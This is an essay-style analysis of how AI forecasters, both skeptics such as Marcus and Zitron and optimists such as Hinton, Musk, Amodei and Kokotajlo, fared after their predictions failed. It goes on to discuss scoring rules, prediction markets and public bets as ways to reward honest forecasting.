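Chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, giving the financial skeptics their best evidence so far. The fall supports the general warning that investors had become too confident. It also makes Zitron's deadline look less foolish than most of his others, since he was off by only a few months.

But Marcus's calls began much earlier, in March 2024, when he first asked whether AI had peaked. In early December 2026 the Nasdaq, an American share index that contains many technology companies, was still about 50% above its March 2024 level. An investor who sold in response to Marcus would have avoided the fall but missed a much larger rise. He also predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the year of the peak, but the index set a record in October 2026. He had allowed, however, that valuations might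 rise before they fell.

Zitron's most substantial warning concerns debts and spending commitments. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve report from November, which found that the big technology companies have more than $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. These include leases that haven't started and contracts that the companies must pay whether or not they use what they bought. Much of the revenue that is supposed to cover these commitments depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone provided $24.1 billion of the roughly $34 billion in AI revenue in Microsoft's 2026 financial year.

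This concern seems serious to me, and it rests on published accounts rather than on his record as a forecaster. The fall in share prices is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it, because neither company has failed to pay. His $4.6 trillion total is less reliable than the figures it combines, because it adds what the cloud companies owe their suppliers to what AI companies owe the cloud companies, and the second sum is meant to help pay the first.

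The fall in share prices doesn't support Zitron's claims that AI has few real customers or that its revenue isn't growing quickly. By his own figures, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft rose from an average of $6 billion a quarter to $10 billion in the latest quarter. Share prices also don't show whether models have stopped improving, since they fell in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus took the market's indifference to the proof as a sign that investors understood its limits. That is reasonable as far as profits go, because investors don't usually pay for pure mathematics.

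The Argument also lists questions that a better financial skeptic could ask without denying that the models work. Is programming alone a large enough market to pay for all the planned data centers? Can OpenAI and Anthropic both survive when competition makes them replace each model before it has earned back its training costs?

### LeCun, Chomsky and Bender

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts only that LLMs are the way to human-level AI. In a 2022 podcast he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT got this right within the year. The failure of such a precise prediction did LeCun no visible harm. He had already shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he remained chief AI scientist at Meta until he left at the end of 2025 to start a company that aims to build systems that learn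 how the physical world behaves. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from investors who were backing his doubts about LLMs as well as his alternative.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had even less to lose. In March 2023 he and two colleagues argued in The New York Times that LLMs' predictions would always be superficial. They suggested that such a system might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which interpreted it correctly. The same month, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refuted Chomsky's whole approach to language. Some peers did therefore criticize Chomsky over LLMs, but linguists had already been arguing about his approach for decades. Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023 and has been unable to take part in the debate since.

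Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is best known for a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. That description is not a prediction that AI progress will stall, because such a system could in principle keep getting better at tests. Two of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google within months of a dispute over the paper, although Google gave other reasons. That is a far heavier penalty than anything that has happened to Marcus or Zitron, and it came before anyone could say whether the paper was right.

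Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots" spread widely, and in 2025 she published a popular book, *The AI Con*, with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Among people impressed by recent progress, the phrase has become a joke. When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and many readers on social media missed the irony and scolded him for demeaning the models. Bender could fairly answer that a proof doesn't settle what a system understands, but most people who repeat the phrase take it as a claim about what LLMs can do.

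### Two skeptics who changed their minds

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test whether AI could handle problems unlike any it had seen. When he helped launch a prize for solving them in June 2024, the organizers announced that progress toward AGI had stalled. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the puzzles, on which earlier GPT models had done very poorly. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

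Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more painfully. In 1979 he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but Deep Blue disproved this. In June 2022 he was still publishing examples of GPT-3's nonsensical answers to silly questions. A year later he told an interviewer that watching his core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience", and that he expected AI to surpass people soon.

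Neither Chollet nor Hofstadter seems to have suffered for admitting error. AI companies kept reporting their scores on Chollet's puzzles, and he started a research company. Hofstadter's admission got more attention from AI researchers than his doubts had. Both men had made their reputations in other ways, so they are only loosely comparable to Zitron, but their experience raises the question of why more skeptics don't admit error if it does this little harm.

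Part of the answer may be the audience each skeptic depends on. Chollet needs AI developers to take his tests seriously, and they would stop if he denied results they could see for themselves. Zitron sells subscriptions at $70 a year to people who are angry about AI. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, describes a loop in which a provocative opinion wins attention until it becomes "a personal brand". A writer in that position could lose readers by admitting that the models have improved, and would be unlikely to win over many programmers.

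### Why readers stay when researchers leave

Luu found the two audiences in different comment sections. On forums where many people use AI for work, somebody had usually pointed out Zitron's mistakes, even if his defenders ignored the corrections. Under a video in which an interviewer challenged his claim that models hadn't improved, the top comments all supported Zitron, and some accused the interviewer of bias. Comment sections attract partisans, so they are weak evidence of how many people hold each view.

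Reasonable people can disagree about the skeptics' record because their experiences with AI bear on different claims. A programmer sees each new model do something the last one couldn't. A teacher grading essays, or a lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief, keeps seeing AI make things up. If Marcus says that LLMs are unreliable and also that they are running out of room to improve, the lawyer will think he was right about the first claim, while the programmer will think he was wrong about the second.

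Zitron's readers also fit Robin Hanson's view that audiences want things other than accuracy from a pundit. One of Zitron's defenders told simianwords that nobody can time a bubble, so the predictions "aren't relevant" and only his analysis and data matter. Luu thinks people cite Zitron mainly so they can say somebody has looked at the numbers. Contempt from AI researchers can help a critic whose readers distrust those researchers, as it eventually did for Hubert Dreyfus.

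Being wrong probably didn't make either man famous. Marcus is well known partly because he has been right about hallucinations and unreliable agents, and people had good reason to invite him to discuss the risks of AI. Zitron's case is less flattering. He saw early that investors might be overpaying, but so did many people in finance whose calculations were better. He wrote a great deal, with certainty and anger. According to the profile in Longreads, he once said "I feel it in my soul" when asked how he knew that a collapse was coming.

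The scarcity of AI critics who are famous, available and sure of themselves probably explains much of the rest, since producers like to have a confident guest on each side, as Tetlock noted. Heer, who thinks the industry deserves harsh criticism, is frustrated that Zitron keeps filling this role when more careful critics exist. Luu recommends one of them, a programmer known as whitequark, whose reasoning he respects but who has a small audience. But Luu guesses that Simon Willison, who writes calmly about what AI tools can and can't do, has more readers than Zitron among programmers.

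Marcus argues that technology reporters pass on the forecasts of Musk, Altman and other executives without looking up earlier ones that failed, and he names only a couple of interviewers who do better. He is hardly neutral, but Heer makes almost the same complaint about Vanity Fair's interview with Zitron. If both are right, an interviewer who doesn't check old predictions helps whoever is being interviewed.

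## How have people fared whose forecasts of rapid AI progress failed?

Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Ray Kurzweil have all made forecasts of rapid AI progress that failed. People have mocked them for it, in Hinton's case for ten years, but none of them has visibly lost a job, an audience or funding as a result. The consequences for Marcus and Zitron have been about as mild, though partly for different reasons.

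### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Read literally, this is a forecast about interpreting scans. The AI Forecast Ledger treats it as a forecast about jobs and marks it as missed, because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Judging him on jobs seems fair, since his advice implied that patients would need fewer radiologists, who are now in short supply.

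In a June 2026 interview, Hinton said the forecast had been "way early" and explained two mistakes. He had assumed that faster reading would mean fewer radiologists, but hospitals did more scans instead. He had also based his view of the profession on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. This is a fuller admission than his earlier defence that he had been speaking only about image analysis. But "early" is a generous description, because if cheaper readings keep leading to more scans, better AI might not shrink the profession for a long time.

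Opponents of AI regulation now use Hinton's old radiology forecast against him. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), which quotes the interview at length, asks how much confidence politicians and activists can deserve if Hinton could be so wrong about a field close to his own. It also overstates his forecast, claiming he predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years.

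In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He was enthusiastic about medical AI, not warning about it, but ten years later the remark gives people a reason to ignore his warnings about AI taking over. Paul Krugman had similar trouble when he doubted Bitcoin, and people answered with his 1998 prediction that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

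Hinton's failed radiology forecast doesn't seem to have hurt his standing among his peers and hosts. He won the Nobel Prize in 2024, three years after his five-year deadline passed, for work unrelated to radiology, and the Toronto lectures where Christiano spoke in November 2026 are named after him. The people with the most to lose were medical students who believed the forecast and chose another specialty, though nobody seems to know how many did.

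### Forecasters with companies to run

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis the following year. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise it.

Investors hardly punished Musk. Tesla's market value rose from about $30 billion at the time of his 2016 promise to more than $1 trillion by the end of 2024. Much of that rise must have had other causes, since Tesla's annual sales grew from about 76,000 cars to nearly 1.8 million. But investors valued Tesla far more highly than other carmakers, and self-driving was one of Musk's main promises to them. Customers had more reason to complain, because some had paid thousands of dollars for a self-driving package that still needed a driver. In August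 2025 a federal judge let a group of them in California sue together.

Musk has predicted dates for AGI just as readily. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, a forecast the Ledger marks as missed. In May 2024, investors put $6 billion into his AI company, xAI. They couldn't yet know that he would miss this deadline, but they had seen him miss deadlines for self-driving since 2017.

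Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, AI was writing far less than that across the software industry. In October he said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but in March he had not limited the forecast to those companies.

Amodei's forecast looks much better in late 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and Todd found that reading those companies' "six months" as anything up to 18 months worked well, which would move Amodei's deadline to September 2026. By that standard he was about right for companies like his own, and probably still wrong for the world's software as a whole. Programmers were meanwhile paying for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it worked, and most presumably didn't care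 that the forecast had missed its original deadline. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. A year later, Newport reported in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that OpenAI's agent had spent 14 minutes failing to pick an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He acknowledged that agents had become impressive at programming, but said he was done with predictions and would react only to what AI could already do.

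Some of Altman's peers agreed that he and others had gone too far. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "overpredictions" in the industry and thought this would be the decade of the agent, not the year. Karpathy's opinion counts among AI researchers, and his criticism seems to be about the largest penalty Altman has faced for the forecast.

### How Kurzweil scored 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who became a director of engineering at Google, claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked the list that Diamandis had linked to and put its accuracy at 7%.

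If both figures cover the same 147 predictions, the two counts differ on more than 110 of them. Luu graded a list on Wikipedia, so the two sets may not be exactly the same. Lateness explains little of the gap, since Kurzweil would still have 78% without the 12 predictions that missed by a year or two. Most of the gap must come from how generously each grader treated predictions that came partly true.

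Luu thinks futurists get high scores in two ways. They make vague predictions and take credit for anything similar that happens, and they make many predictions but mention only the correct ones. Someone who is right 4% of the time can still list 20 correct predictions after making 500.

Kurzweil also has a habit Luu calls "rounding up". In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. Anyone who lived to see that could expect to live indefinitely. Luu found that life expectancy at the time was growing by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide growth came from poorer countries catching up. Among groups of Americans who already lived longer than average, it was growing by about 0.1.

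Luu's 7% may be too harsh on Kurzweil. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an outside assessment, called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". It pointed out that his predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions, so being right even 30% of the time would be much better than chance. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* also objects to Luu's grading, and discusses a more lenient verdict by Holden Karnofsky, who rated Kurzweil between "fine" and "mediocre".

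A percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions. Kurzweil attempted much harder predictions and did badly, but that doesn't make him a worse forecaster than someone who only predicts that little will change.

His best-known forecast about AI isn't due until 2029. He has said for decades that a machine will pass the Turing test by then, conversing so well that judges take it for a person. The Ledger lists that forecast as on track. If it comes true, it will probably help his reputation more than Luu's count has hurt it, especially since people kept repeating the 86% after Luu published his own figure in 2022.

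### How the press covered Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo hasn't yet missed the date in the title of "AI 2027", but the press has treated him as if he had. In December 2025 his group published a new forecasting model. The next month The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "doomsayer" who was rethinking humanity's end.

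AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several of these articles for comparing two different things. The old date, 2027, was the year the group had thought most likely. The new date came from running the model with the median estimates of Eli Lifland, a colleague who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years rather than the seven suggested by the headlines.

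His group has also published his earlier medians. The first two are rough conversions from other forecasts he made at the time, and the one for November 2020 referred to a "point of no return", not to AGI itself.

| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | His median date |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" appeared | 2028 |
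| January 2026 | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

By far the biggest changes to Kokotajlo's date moved it earlier, and they came before most journalists had heard of him. The April 2026 revision undid more than half of the delay, and Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced it with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It seems to have drawn far fewer headlines than there were in January. In October, Voss (2026) still gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's median in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, though on a minor website that few people are likely to rely on.

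In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group's November 10 announcement got more attention: Lifland and colleagues brought their date for AI to replace human researchers forward to 2027, and gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. Two days later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the change in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"). Mowshowitz (2026) listed the announcement first among several people's new dates in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published by the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

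But Christiano's lectures and METR's figures on Anthropic also came out in November, so Kokotajlo's group was part of a larger story. The April revision is a better comparison with January's because the group's new numbers were the main news both times. Journalists probably just find it more newsworthy when someone who predicts doom seems to be backing down than when he moves his estimate by 18 months.

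Despite this, he has kept his audience and, judging by Axios' coverage, his credibility. The group says that almost a million people visited its website in the weeks after "AI 2027" appeared, and that its members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. In July 2026, six months after the headlines about the delay, the group gave Axios an early look at its next essay, which proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) mentioned that Vice President JD Vance had read the previous one.

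### When is "early" a fair excuse?

People who say they were only early want credit for predicting what would happen, even though they got the date wrong. How much credit they deserve depends partly on what other people were predicting at the time. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 typically expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. That was about 28 years too late, whereas someone who had told them it would happen within six months would have been too early by more than a year.

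If a forecast is merely early, the predicted wait should get shorter as time passes. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that in about ten years, life expectancy would start growing by more than a year every year. In 2016 he put the date at 2029, so the wait had grown to 13 years. Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars had the same problem for years. Kokotajlo's wait grew from about three years to five between April 2025 and January 2026, then shrank back to about three by April 2026.

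Zitron's admirers say that he is early too. That can be a reasonable defence of a predicted stock market crash, but not of a claim that models had stopped improving in 2024, because a stall in 2027 wouldn't undo the progress in between. Luu quotes a friend who was baffled to see people defend the claim this way, and wondered whether they expected to learn that 2026 models were no better than 2024 ones. The excuse is therefore easier to use for a forecast of rapid progress, which later success can partly vindicate, than for a denial that AI will get any better.

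But being "early" can't explain why people were lenient before the predicted ability arrived. Tesla's shares rose while its cars still needed drivers, and Musk raised money for xAI long before anyone could say whether his date for AGI was close. Investors' potential returns are a better explanation in these cases. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of becoming worth 30 times what an investor pays for a stake. On average, the stake triples in value. If success comes three years late, and the investor discounts returns by 20% a year, the stake is still worth about 1.7 times its price. Backing the founder remains a good bet despite the costly delay, and an investor who insisted on founders with accurate dates might miss the company.

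The rewards of capital explain well how the executives fared, but they explain very little about the other forecasters. Hinton wasn't raising money, and his forecast failed, since radiologists are still at work. But he had an enormous reputation in a different field, and radiology was a small part of what people knew about him. Kurzweil's score survived mainly because hardly anyone checked it. Kokotajlo's group is a nonprofit with no product to sell, and it had stated its uncertainty from the start.

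Acting too soon also harms some people more than others. An investor who buys early still owns the shares when the product arrives. A medical student who gave up radiology in 2016 can't get the ten years back, even if AI replaces radiologists in 2040.

### Promises, warnings and crying wolf

Forecasters who warn of disaster ask people to take burdensome precautions, so their false alarms may annoy people more than an executive's late product does. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

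The advocates reply that critics rarely name a predicted disaster whose date has passed. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people was five to 20 years away, so nobody can call his forecast a false alarm before 2043. When one worried writer asked on Twitter around the end of 2024 for specific warnings that had already failed, no reply contained one. That is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the question and many of them shared the writer's fears. The lack of failed predictions is also partly due to forecasters who won't give a date by which they could be proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has repeatedly refused to give one.

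Critics have a stronger case about policy. Some safety groups wanted strict controls on AI systems trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, a level that at least one harmless, freely available model had already passed. People can reasonably ask for a precaution without predicting a catastrophe in its absence, just as they insure houses that probably won't burn down. Still, anyone who saw those proposals and then used such a model without incident had some reason to take the next proposal less seriously.

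Even perfectly calibrated warnings of unlikely events will usually look like false alarms. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. If the chance is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that no takeover will happen that year and people will remember him for having worried about one. If he correctly gave the same estimate three years running, there would still be a 73% chance of no takeover in that time.

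A forecaster whose warning of rapid AI progress didn't come true could say that people had heeded it, but that doesn't always convince others. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored dates with only two digits for the year. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people now remember the episode as a panic over nothing.

On the other hand, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's career suggests that audiences don't always abandon people whose predictions of disaster fail, although he was writing about famine rather than AI. In 1968 he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Instead, food production grew faster than the population. He published a sequel in 1990, and in 2015 he said his language would now be "even more apocalyptic". Luu looked briefly at other well-known pessimists and found that they were no more accurate than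 the optimists and made much the same mistakes.

The clearest disadvantage of warning people is that forecasters gain so little from being right. In the earlier model, a large reward for correctly predicting rapid progress halved the threshold probability. An executive who promises a profitable product can hope for such a reward, but someone who predicts an AI takeover can't, because a takeover may leave nobody alive to give it. Warnings do bring attention when they are made, and a forecaster can be right about the technology before any disaster follows. In November 2026, for example, AI seemed to be speeding up research five months ahead of Kokotajlo's scenario. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that he felt afraid, sad and angry.

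## Can bets, prediction markets and public scoring correct unequal penalties?

When audiences penalize failed skeptical and optimistic forecasts unequally, forecasters partly fit their public statements to the audience instead of saying what they believe. Public scoring, prediction markets and bets each give them a separate reason to say what they think. These methods work fairly well on people who agree to take part, including several AI skeptics who plainly admitted it when they were wrong. They have much less effect on commentators who never take part.

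### How a score rewards honesty

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared).

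Suppose she privately thinks AI has a 70% chance of reaching some named ability this year. If she says 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 50% to sound sober, she expects 0.25, and if she says 20%, she expects 0.46. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* expects a penalty of:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain she is, so nothing she says can change it. The second part is zero when she is honest and grows with the size of the distortion in either direction. Saying 90% would also give her a score of 0.25, so the score penalizes exaggeration and excessive caution equally.

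Her audience still imposes its own penalties, though. Suppose that if rapid progress doesn't happen, she loses 4 points of standing times the probability she gave it. If it does happen, she loses 1 point times the probability she gave to a stall. If she cares about a point of Brier penalty as much as a point of standing, her best report is 45%. If she cares about it ten times as much, her best report is 67.5%. The score encourages honesty only to the extent that she or her employer cares about it.

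The Brier score also penalizes people who call an event impossible only slightly more than those who call it unlikely. When an event happens, someone who gave it 7%, as Todd did for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank, gets a penalty of 0.86, while someone who gave it 1% gets 0.98. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, those penalties are 2.7 and 4.6, and anyone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. The choice of score matters for AI because some of the skeptics' worst errors concerned things they had nearly ruled out.

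### Putting a price on a forecast

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a certain event happens, such as AI proving a particular theorem by a certain date. If the contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 20 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% can buy the opposite contract for 70 cents and expects it to be worth 90 cents. People therefore read the price as a rough probability. Kalshi runs markets like this with real money and Manifold runs them with play money, while Metaculus asks people for probabilities and scores them.

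A trader in a prediction market can expect to profit from betting on rapid AI progress whenever she thinks it is more likely than the price implies, even if she isn't confident enough to risk scorn by predicting it publicly. She also doesn't have to tell her colleagues about the bet.

In a 1995 paper, "Could Gambling Save Science?", Robin Hanson argued that academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right, and proposed betting markets on disputed scientific claims. A researcher with an unfashionable view could profit by betting against colleagues who dismissed it, and the price would show everyone what informed people were willing to stake. A funder could also put money into a market on a question it wanted answered, which would reward whoever found good evidence without the funder having to choose the people or the method. Hanson spent most of the paper on possible problems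 with his proposal.

In 2011, Shane Legg's colleagues thought his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 was crazy. In a prediction market, he could have bought contracts cheaply and sold them once opinion moved his way, without waiting until 2028. An ordinary bet between two people usually doesn't let either side cash out early.

### Four wagers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was mocking inflated claims about AI on social media. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, bet him $250 that by 2030 AI would write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt agreed to pay three times as much if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Besiroglu (2025) explains in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* that the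 AI had to work without detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and that Litt would be the judge.

Litt was still cautious after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answering "Obviously not." By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. He could have waited, since the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but he thought one would come very soon.

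Litt told Be Giant that he had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were good at a small part of what mathematicians do, and their superhuman knowledge made up for skills they still lacked. So he was partly right about which skills were missing, but the date he inferred from this was wrong.

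Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten challenges that Marcus still cites by the end of 2027. Some are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others include writing legal briefs without invented cases, 10,000 lines of bug-free code and Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. Each man also promised to donate the same sum to a charity of his own choice if he won, so losing wouldn't leave either of them poorer than winning.

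The odds show more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. The bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning. Marcus's side is attractive to anyone who puts Brundage's chance below that, including many people who expect rapid progress. Both men advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Litt's bet is better evidence of a skeptic's beliefs, because it made sense for him only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

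In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). The bet is still open. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the bet's tasks, "or maybe any".

Marcus could also win even if AI had advanced very quickly. If AI did the other seven tasks perfectly, Brundage would still need at least one of the Pulitzer-caliber books, the screenplays or the Nobel-caliber discoveries. The bet is a reasonable test of general intelligence, as the bettors wanted, but a win for Marcus would not show that progress had stalled.

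After ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 2029. He made the $500 bet in January 2023 with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that new technologies overpromise at least 95% of the time, and he thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

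Less than three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A, with the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected perhaps a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. To check that the model hadn't seen the answers, he gave it an exam from an entirely new course. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it beat all his students. But he declined to concede the bet, whose terms run until 2029. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and pointed out that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay.

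In the fourth wager, made in June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader known as Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated prompts, such as one for a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. Alexander would win if an AI got three of five such scenes right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. In September 2022 he announced that he had already won with pictures from Google's Imagen. He had replaced the people in the prompts with robots because Imagen wouldn't draw people, and readers objected that the pictures didn't match the prompts even with that change. Marcus also attacked the claim. Alexander withdrew it, then declared victory again in July 2025, after an OpenAI model had met the terms.

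### What did conceding cost the losers?

Conceding doesn't seem to have hurt Litt. The economics blog Marginal Revolution wrote favorably about his February admission (*Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). On September 1, a month after he conceded the bet, the venture capital firm a16z presented him as a guide to AI in mathematics (Li and Litt, 2026, in *Daniel Litt*). Another investor, Bain Capital Ventures, invited him to explain an AI's disproof of an old conjecture (*'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*).

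Venture capitalists have money in AI and probably enjoy hearing from a skeptic who has changed his mind, so these invitations may not reflect what mathematicians think of him. He is also an expert on a subject that suddenly interested many people, so he might have received more invitations whatever he had bet. He was still able to concede without becoming an enthusiast, and in the a16z conversation he argued that models still struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

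Barnett had himself lost a bet graciously. In 2022 he and Besiroglu offered even odds that, by the start of 2026, AI would pass no more than one of several milestones, including scoring above 80% on every subject in a broad knowledge test and training a single model on hardware that would cost $1 billion (Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*). Barnett conceded in 2023, while he still had a slim chance of winning. Other forum users congratulated him on following up. One said he would have been less worried about the future if Barnett had been right, and another asked whom he should defer to now if he wanted to believe that AI was a long way off.

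Barnett bet against people who expected very fast progress, and a few months later bet against Caplan, who expected very little. The bets were consistent because Barnett's own view was in between. Besiroglu took the slower side in 2022 and the faster side against Litt in 2025. Bets suit such people better than television debates do, because bettors can oppose both extremes or change sides when the evidence changes.

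Litt, Barnett and Caplan all have audiences that respect betting and admire people who admit mistakes. We can't tell from their cases whether a columnist known for sounding certain would be treated the same way. We also can't tell how much worse refusing to admit an obvious error would have been, since hardly anyone in their position refused.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published a set of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel. He grades them every New Year's Day and plans to continue until 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. This is better than counting hits because readers can see whether his errors lean one way.

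Brooks still has to decide what his own words meant. In 2018 he predicted that people would agree on the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. At the start of 2024 he counted this as accurate because of ChatGPT and similar models. A stricter grader might have disagreed, since LLMs are themselves deep learning. Brooks keeps the original wording public, so readers can dispute his scoring.

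The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, so 48% were hits, or 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit. Of the latest ten, made in 2025, two were hits and five were partly right, so the success rate is 20% if the partly right forecasts count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The State of AI Report (2026) advises readers to be suspicious of the partly right verdicts and publishes a reason for each verdict.

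The report also counts predictions that come true late as misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Counting half credit, its predictions scored 75% on what AI companies would do, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics.

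The State of AI Report's 48% success rate is much lower than the 16 out of 17 that Marcus awarded himself for 2025, but the report tries to forecast unusual events. It notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but give readers no information. A fair comparison would need both forecasters' probabilities on the same questions.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come closer to this because she gave probabilities. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she named two tasks in each of five categories, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Several successes on the harder tasks would suggest that she expected too little of AI, and several failures on the easier ones that she expected too much.

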